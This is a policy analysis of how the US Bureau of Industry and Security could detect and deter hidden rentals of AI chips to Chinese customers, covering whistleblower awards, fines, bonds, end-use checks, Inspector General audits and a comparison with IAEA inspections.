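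Critics worry that awards encourage baseless accusations or lead employees to bypass their own company. A Harvard Business School study found no support for either concern, according to *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says*, a summary by Constantine Cannon, as the law firm Smoak writes for was then called. IAPS adds that three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers in the 2021 fiscal year had first tried to report internally.

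Reporting a hidden rental internally gives an honest company the chance to stop it or apply for a licence, but it also gives a dishonest one time to close the account and tidy up its records before BIS arrives.

People might also arrange violations to report them and collect the award. Grunewald considers this unlikely because the award is only a fraction of the fine, so the conspirators would lose money as a group. An employee could still profit by leading an employer into a violation and leaving the employer to pay the fine, though Grunewald knew of no such case in other programmes.

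### The anonymous tip in Singapore

The $390 million server case in Singapore began with an anonymous tip, according to the minister for home affairs, who said the tip did not come from the United States or any other government (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Investigators suspected that someone had lied about the final destination, and police arrested and charged three men in February 2025.

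Prosecutors said the cases against Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, two executives of the Aperia Group, involved about $250 million, and the case against a third man, Li Ming, involved about $140 million, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*.

Prosecutors allege that Wei, Woon and the group's chief financial officer falsely told suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Li allegedly told Super Micro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep the servers it bought and lease them to others. A rental business is a convenient cover story for a smuggler because it explains why a small company with no AI products needs so many servers. An inspector could test that story by asking to see the servers. If the company had kept and leased them, the visit would have confirmed its account but revealed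 nothing about its customers.

The authorities have not said who sent the tip. It may have come from an insider, as IAPS assumes, or from a competitor or a former business partner. It came before senators introduced the bill that would create export awards, so it is better evidence of the value of tips than of the effect of paying for them.

The investigation has been slow, partly because it crosses borders. In March 2025 the minister did not know whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, and Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for information. Prosecutors charged four companies in July 2026 and a fifth person in November (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*), 21 months after the first charges. A whistleblower hoping for an American award would have to wait for such an investigation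 to end in a fine and for the fine to be collected.

### Reasons to stay silent

Reporting is riskier for people outside the United States. An engineer in Johor who copies a customer's contract may breach a confidentiality agreement and local privacy law, and an American award would not protect the engineer from a lawsuit at home. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids people and organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement without official approval. Employees of a Chinese customer may know who owns the company and what it is training, but they would take the greatest risk by reporting.

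Some people report violations despite such risks. China was among the top five foreign sources of tips to the SEC in 2025. But those tips concerned financial markets, and a Chinese employee may consider it much more serious to help an American agency restrict China's access to AI chips.

Many employees may not realise there is anything to report. If a Singapore company rents 400 B200s and pays on time, the technician who sets up its account has no reason to ask who owns it. The salesperson may know that the owner is Chinese without knowing that the rental exceeds a TPP limit or whether the operator has a licence. Smuggling is easier to recognise, because an employee who sees servers with swapped labels being taken out at night will suspect a crime even without knowing the EAR.

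BIS could reduce this problem by explaining the rule to data centre staff and publishing examples of suspicious rentals. It could also require operators to post a notice giving the threshold as numbers of common chips. But the best-hidden violations have the fewest potential whistleblowers, and none of these measures would help if, for example, only one director knew about the customer's parent company.

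### How large a fine would have to be

Fines could make up for a low chance of detection if they were large enough. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). A person who cares only about money, and is neutral about risk, will break a rule if the gain exceeds the average penalty. A fine therefore deters only if

chance of paying the penalty × penalty > gain

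Inspectors are expensive, while announcing a larger fine costs the government almost nothing, so Becker's reasoning seems to support few inspections and very high fines.

If, as estimated earlier, auditors have a 95 percent chance of detecting missing chips but only a 14 percent chance of detecting a hidden rental, the penalty for a hidden rental would have to be about seven times the penalty for missing chips to deter the same gain.

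Suppose a Malaysian reseller can earn $3 million more by renting 400 B200s to a hidden Chinese customer than by renting them to anyone else. At $50,000 each, the chips are worth $20 million. If BIS treats that as the value of the transaction, the maximum civil fine is twice as much, or $40 million.

| Chance of paying the penalty | Smallest penalty that deters a $3 million gain | Largest gain that a $40 million fine deters |
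|---|---|---|
| 95% | $3.2 million | $38 million |
| 26% | $11.5 million | $10.4 million |
| 14% | $21.4 million | $5.6 million |
| 7% | $42.9 million | $2.8 million |

The last row assumes that auditors detect 14 percent of violations and BIS penalises half of those it hears about. That is possible, since Grunewald reports that BIS has been reluctant to impose civil fines without evidence that a company knew about a violation. Under these assumptions, even the maximum fine would be too small.

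If a reseller has a 14 percent chance of having to pay a fine, BIS has the legal power to impose a large enough one, but the reseller may not have the money. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) describes this situation. A company with $2 million in assets loses no more from a $21 million fine than from a $2 million one, so the larger fine has no extra deterrent effect. Even if BIS had a 95 percent chance of catching this reseller, the reseller's average loss would be only $1.9 million, less than the $3 million gain.

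If the reseller kept its extra $3 million in profits, it would have $5 million to lose. A 95 percent chance of losing that would deter it, but a 14 percent chance would not, because the average loss would be only $700,000. Owners can also take the profits out of the company. Singapore Law Watch reported that prosecutors in the Singapore case believe Wei received an eight-figure dividend and Woon a seven-figure bonus from a company involved.

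Authorities can sometimes recover money from the owners. Chua reported that Singaporean police barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Together, these are worth about US$43 million, roughly a ninth of the $390 million at issue. Prison can also deter people whose companies have no money, and the fraud offence in Singapore carries a sentence of up to 20 years. But US prosecutors must prove that an export violation was wilful, and the person responsible may live in a country that will not extradite them.

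BIS could instead hold the data centre operator responsible for its resellers' customers. An operator with 5,000 B200s has chips worth about $250 million and probably needs BIS's permission to buy more, so it has a lot to lose and would have a reason to demand the resellers' records. The November rule's knowledge test weakens this incentive, because an operator that asks for a customer list may learn something that makes it liable. Deliberately avoiding the information also counts as knowledge, but BIS would have to prove that the avoidance was deliberate.

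### Bonds and insurance

A bond would deal with the reseller's lack of money by collecting the penalty in advance. The importer or reseller would deposit money, or provide a bank guarantee, before receiving the chips, and would lose it if BIS proved a violation. Gujarat's regulator used such bonds and, in the year before the experiment began, required about 3 percent of the plants studied to post one.

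Like a fine, a bond must be larger when violations are harder to detect. To deter the reseller in the example, the bond would have to be about $3.2 million if the chance of detection were 95 percent and $21.4 million, more than the price of the chips, if it were 14 percent. If tying up money costs 5 percent a year, the larger bond would raise the annual cost from about $160,000 to $1.07 million, and honest resellers would have to pay it too. Many small companies could not get a guarantee of that size at any price. BIS might accept this, since the remaining companies would be able to pay a fine, but it would also reduce competition among lawful cloud providers.

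Compulsory insurance might be cheaper than a bond, because a company pays a premium instead of setting aside the whole penalty. The insurer would also want to know who was renting the chips before it agreed to cover the fine. But insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate violations, and they would have to rely on much the same contracts and company registers as an auditor. With either insurance or a bond, the government would still have to prove the violation before anyone had to pay.

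## Why government enforcement meets the same obstacles

BIS looks for violations abroad mainly through end-use checks, in which an American official visits a foreign company to confirm that it is genuine and is using the goods it bought as promised. When the goods are rented chips, the official faces much the same difficulty as a private auditor would.

### How an end-use check works

A check begins with research in the United States. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) explains that BIS analysts search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments. They notify the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges a date with the help of the local US embassy. The officer then visits, collects evidence and recommends a rating:

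- Favourable: the buyer is complying with the licence and the EAR.
- Unfavourable: there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to another user.
- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or was not at its address.

A supervisor decides the final rating. If the rating is unfavourable or unverified, an analyst should put the company on an internal watch list so that BIS examines its future licence applications more closely. An unfavourable rating should also lead to an investigation. If BIS could not verify a company, it can add the company to its public Unverified List, which restricts what the company can receive.

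Suppose an officer visits a data centre in Johor that has received 5,000 B200s, bringing the licence, the invoice, the air waybill and photographs of the servers. The officer can use these to find the machines and check that none are missing. But they don't show who should be using the chips unless the licence lists the permitted tenants. The officer can ask for the rental contracts, but has no police powers in Malaysia and sees only what the operator chooses to produce. If the chips are present and the contracts look ordinary, the officer will probably give a favourable rating, even if one tenant has an undisclosed parent company in Hangzhou.

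The operator also usually knows that the officer is coming, so it has time to suspend an unlicensed tenant's account and remove the contract from its files.

### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General, the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, published two audits of these checks in 2026. The May audit covered 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia and Belarus. Officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

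BIS replied that almost 20 percent of the checks had unfavorable results, which it took as a sign that the checks worked. But most of those were unverified checks, in which the officer never learned what had happened to the goods. Officers found signs of a violation in only about 6 percent of all checks. Neither figure measures how common violations are, because analysts choose suspicious-looking shipments to check.

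The analysts made their selections largely by searching millions of shipping records with manual queries and spreadsheets. One looked at transactions up to a year old, and another went back five years. Most did not know about or did not use the document that sets BIS's priorities. A senior official compared the work to finding a needle in a haystack.

Follow-up on the checks was also inconsistent. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined 157 of them in detail and found that 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's case system. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had not led to an investigation. In 15 of the 94 unverified checks, BIS had not added the company to the watch list, and in one case it took 706 days to do so. One officer reported that a company had ignored requests for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be receiving goods. The officer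 recommended adding the company to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

BIS opened 290 cases relating to Russia or Belarus during the audit period and had closed only seven. BIS normally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, which helps explain the low number. The Inspector General decided that seven cases were too few to judge how well BIS pursues violators.

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026), examined all 642 checks that BIS had approved on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. American companies made about 9.35 million exports there in those years, so BIS selected roughly one in 14,600. It selected a larger share of the exports that concern it, because the total includes many that don't, such as farm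 products.

More worrying, 99 of the 642 checks were still open in the case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, the delay had kept companies with bad results off the watch list. BIS management learned of the backlog from the audit, partly because the case system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of it.

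Most of the failures in both audits are administrative. A better computer system and firmer supervisors could put companies on a watch list promptly, and a well-run private auditor might do so without being told. But better administration would not let an officer in Johor see any more than they can now. BIS would be adding the search for remote users to a system that has struggled with the simpler job of following up on shipped goods.

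### Officers and money

BIS carried out 2,988 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year for all types of goods. It had 11 export control officers and one analyst stationed abroad, plus two agents who travelled from the United States to places the others did not cover. If the 12 people abroad had done all the checks, each would have made one visit every two working days. One officer has been responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, which include four of the five countries where the November rule now requires licences for most buyers.

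Aarne and Grunewald's plan calls for 840 inspections a year per million chips. At that rate, the inspections BIS conducts in a year would cover about 1.8 million chips, if its officers inspected nothing else.

Congress has been willing to fund more enforcement, though not as much as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants. The agency's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million and 830 positions. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress this would raise the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30. Torres' *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports that BIS received $235 million and asked for $450 million for the following year.

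The 2027 request includes 290 more enforcement agents in the United States and 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposed $414.2 million, but the proposal had not yet become law.

It is hard to say how many people BIS needs. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 without a long-term workforce plan. The Inspector General asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, but BIS refused, saying that a target would push officers to rush their visits. This fear is reasonable, because officers judged on their number of visits would have the same reason to neglect rental contracts as auditors judged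 on their chip counts.

For remote use, analysts may be a better investment than officers. In 2022, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, examined BIS's tools in *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*. Former officials interviewed for the paper said that the Russian or Chinese military could set up a shell company in days, while BIS might take years to expose it. BIS analysts were working mainly with Google searches and Excel. CSIS thought that modern software could make them five to ten times as productive, for example by spotting that a supposed tractor manufacturer shared a phone number with a supplier to the Russian army. The same kind of search could connect a cloud customer in Singapore to a parent company in Beijing, if BIS had the customer's name.

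### The 2026 review of rented chips

BIS began to study the rental market in August 2026. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS enforcement staff were drawing up two lists of countries. One covered countries with black markets that moved restricted chips into China, and the other covered countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for enforcement staff because the rentals were generally legal.

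The review followed the July release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that scored close to the best American systems on benchmarks. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated this with the Commerce Department, and BIS started its review a few days later. Commerce had earlier shelved a draft rule that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

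BIS was still working out which countries hosted Chinese customers about three months before the November rule made it responsible for identifying those customers.

### No case on remote access alone

No prosecution or penalty up to early December 2026 appears to have been based on remote access alone. In their 16 November statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor investigations under the Trump administration and described them all as accused smugglers. The Applied Materials settlement also concerned shipments. Megaspeed might become the first major case involving a cloud company's Chinese customers, but the published suspicion is that chips went to China, and no charges were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

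The lack of cases is weak evidence about whether the new rule can be enforced. Most rentals broke no rule before 19 November, and providers with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If cases take the usual four to five years, BIS might not close one over a violation in the rule's first week until 2031.

Before November, BIS could act against a rental mainly under the military and weapons restrictions that Baker McKenzie described, so it would have had to prove both what the computing was for and that the provider knew. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS impose penalties for the remote access itself, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). For now, an enforcer has to tie the rental to a shipment or transfer.

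Penalties for other export violations have risen steeply. The two departments claimed an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration, and Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, called the earlier penalties "anemic". But CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that the government has cut back on training and outreach to companies. Higher penalties with less outreach are a poor combination for remote access, because a reseller in Johor who doesn't know about the 12 million TPP threshold will not be deterred by a fine for exceeding it.

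### What only a government can do

BIS and a private auditor share four obstacles, but a government has ways around some of them that an auditor lacks.

| Obstacle | Export auditor | BIS officer on a visit | What a government can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote use does not change the chip's appearance | Sees servers running | Sees the same servers | Intelligence on what the customer is building |
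| The records are abroad | Reads what the audit contract covers | Reads what the operator produces | Subpoenas to American banks and suppliers, requests to foreign police |
| The host country has to consent | Needs local law to permit the audit | Needs the host government to accept the visit | Diplomatic pressure, refusal of licences |
| Owners can hide | Searches company registers | Searches the same registers and licence files | Intelligence, bank records, witnesses who want a lighter sentence |

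An auditor may get consent more easily than the US government, since a foreign government that objects to American officials inspecting its data centres might tolerate a Swiss testing company that the data centre has hired. The US government has the advantage in the other three rows.

Dollar payments usually pass through a bank in the United States, so a subpoena to that bank might reveal that a company in Beijing was paying a Singapore tenant's bills. Only a government could collect customer lists from competing cloud providers and add up what one Chinese company rents from all of them. But collecting those lists would affect many lawful users. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology noted that if a customer can split a job among ten clusters, the threshold for monitoring may have to be ten times lower.

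The same institute asked whether intelligence agencies are now best placed to make enforcement credible. These agencies might learn who controls a shell company without seeing its papers, which is outside evidence that an auditor lacks. But prosecutors may not be able to present secret evidence in court without exposing its source, and when the White House accused Moonshot, it named no intermediary that anyone could check.

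The power to question people also has limits, because an export case depends on what the seller knew, and even sworn testimony may not establish that. On 1 December, members of two House committees spent 11 hours interviewing Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the month before. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to the senior Democrat present, Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. But the committee's Republican majority said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks it had made on the company.

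Foreign police can enter buildings and demand documents where American officers cannot. Singaporean officials joined the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed, but the joint statement does not disclose what they found. Singapore's police later found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations in server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, and the authorities barred her from returning. Inquiries into the company and six other people continue. Singapore was applying its own law on false declarations, and a rental that breaks only an American rule might give its police nothing to investigate.

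American pressure can make governments more cooperative. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would put a company on the Unverified List if a foreign government prevented an end-use check on it for 60 days, and would begin moving the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. Checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in fiscal year 2023. The end of pandemic restrictions probably helped, but the threat gave Chinese companies a strong reason to want the checks to go ahead.

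BIS's most useful power over remote access may be cutting off supply, because it can do so without proving a violation. It put Megaspeed on the Entity List by citing a risk of diversion. It can also notify a supplier, in an "is informed" letter, that sales to a particular customer need a licence. The supplier can then no longer say it did not know. BIS could therefore act on a suspicion about a data centre's tenants that is well founded but would never convince a jury. However, mistakes would seriously harm innocent companies, and chips already delivered would keep running.

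BIS was slow to use these powers against Megaspeed. It listed the company 17 months after the visit. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed voluntarily and never received an "is informed" letter about the company. Gioino reports that the Treasury secretary blamed the commerce secretary for the delay, and that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has demanded a list of all such letters issued since January 2025.

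House Democrats are also asking whether Nvidia interfered with the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, because the company contacted the investigators directly in August 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). BIS says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book", and Nvidia says it was consulting officials, as American companies do. Whatever the inquiry finds, an agency whose leaders deal regularly with a large chip maker can face pressure to be lenient, much as an auditor can from its client.

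### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

International nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent inspectors to Iraq to account for the nuclear material the country had declared, mainly fuel for research reactors. The inspectors found the material where it should have been. But Iraq was also working on a secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, the site the inspectors were visiting, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

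The programme was discovered after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq and governments supplied them with intelligence. The IAEA then changed how it worked in other countries. Its board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Under the protocol, a country reports much more, including some research that involves no nuclear material, and inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, sometimes with only two hours' notice.

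Inspectors also began wiping surfaces with cloths and sending the cloths to laboratories, because enriching uranium releases microscopic particles that settle on walls and equipment. In 2003, Iran let them sample a workshop in Tehran only after extensive renovation, but laboratories still found particles of enriched uranium.

An auditor who counts 5,000 chips is in roughly the position of a nuclear inspector at Tuwaitha in Iraq before 1991. All the declared items are present, and the forbidden activity is somewhere the auditor has no right to look. BIS could copy the wider access that nuclear inspectors gained later by making licences conditional on the right to read resellers' contracts and payment records. It would be harder to find an equivalent of the cloth swipes that inspectors use to detect traces of nuclear material, because although a power meter can detect training, the customer's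 ownership leaves no physical trace in the building.

The IAEA's wider access also depends on consent. In 1993 it asked to inspect two sites in North Korea after laboratory results contradicted the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. BIS has more leverage than the IAEA over a data centre operator that wants to buy next year's chips, but not over one that already has all the chips it needs.

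### Whether a shared obstacle excuses the auditors

If BIS cannot detect remote use either, supporters of export auditors can argue that auditors should not be rejected for the same failing. This argument works where auditors would add to what BIS already does, as they would for exports to most countries. For example, an exporter sending chips to Japan needs no country licence, and needs a licence under the remote access provision only if it knows about a large Chinese customer. If that customer is well hidden, nobody reviews the sale. An auditor who visited the data centre afterwards would be an improvement, even with only a small chance of finding the customer.

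BIS could get the same benefit in Malaysia by making audits a condition of export licences. Members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group thought it "quite doable" to make exports for data centres abroad conditional on screened users, approved locations and auditable compliance.

The argument is weaker if the audit replaces the licence review, as it would under the licence exception, one of the two routes Aarne and Grunewald offer. Suppose ten buyers in Malaysia plan to rent chips to hidden Chinese customers, another ten plan to smuggle the chips, and a licence review would stop three in each group. Assume also, as in the earlier estimates, that auditors would detect 14 percent of hidden rentals and 95 percent of missing chips within six months.

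| | Hidden rentals that escape, out of 10 | Smuggling plans that escape, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence review only | 7 | 7 |
| Audit only | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Both | 6 | 0.4 |

With these numbers, replacing the review with an audit would be an excellent choice for smuggling but a bad one for remote use. An audit also happens after delivery, so even the rentals it catches would already have supplied some computing, whereas refusing a licence prevents the delivery.

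Over a five-year rental, auditors would make about 30 visits. If each visit had an independent 5 percent chance of finding a given hidden customer, the auditors would find nearly four-fifths of the hidden customers, many more than the review would. But if the same false papers misled every auditor, the later visits would add almost nothing.

The advocates' best reply is that a licence review cannot give this assurance either. An official reads what the applicant has written, usually once and before many of the tenants have signed up. Kessler told Congress that under the previous administration BIS was "rubber-stamping" licences even for sensitive technology. Once it has granted a licence, BIS has about 1,500 checks a year to cover the entire world. An auditor would at least return, and BIS could move staff from routine applications to investigating the auditors' reports. If reviews stop only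 one hidden rental in ten, the audit does better even in the table's six-month comparison.

This is a strong reply to anyone who compares auditors with an ideal licensing system, but licence reviews have two advantages that deserve more weight. First, BIS shares applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can check a buyer's name against intelligence that no private auditor would see. Second, an applicant has to answer questions about its tenants before it gets the chips, whereas an auditor who cannot get an answer has to persuade BIS to act against a data centre that is already running.

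BIS could limit the exception to data centres without large Chinese customers. Auditors would then count the chips, and officials would review only the cases that raised questions about remote use. But BIS would first have to know which data centres have such customers.
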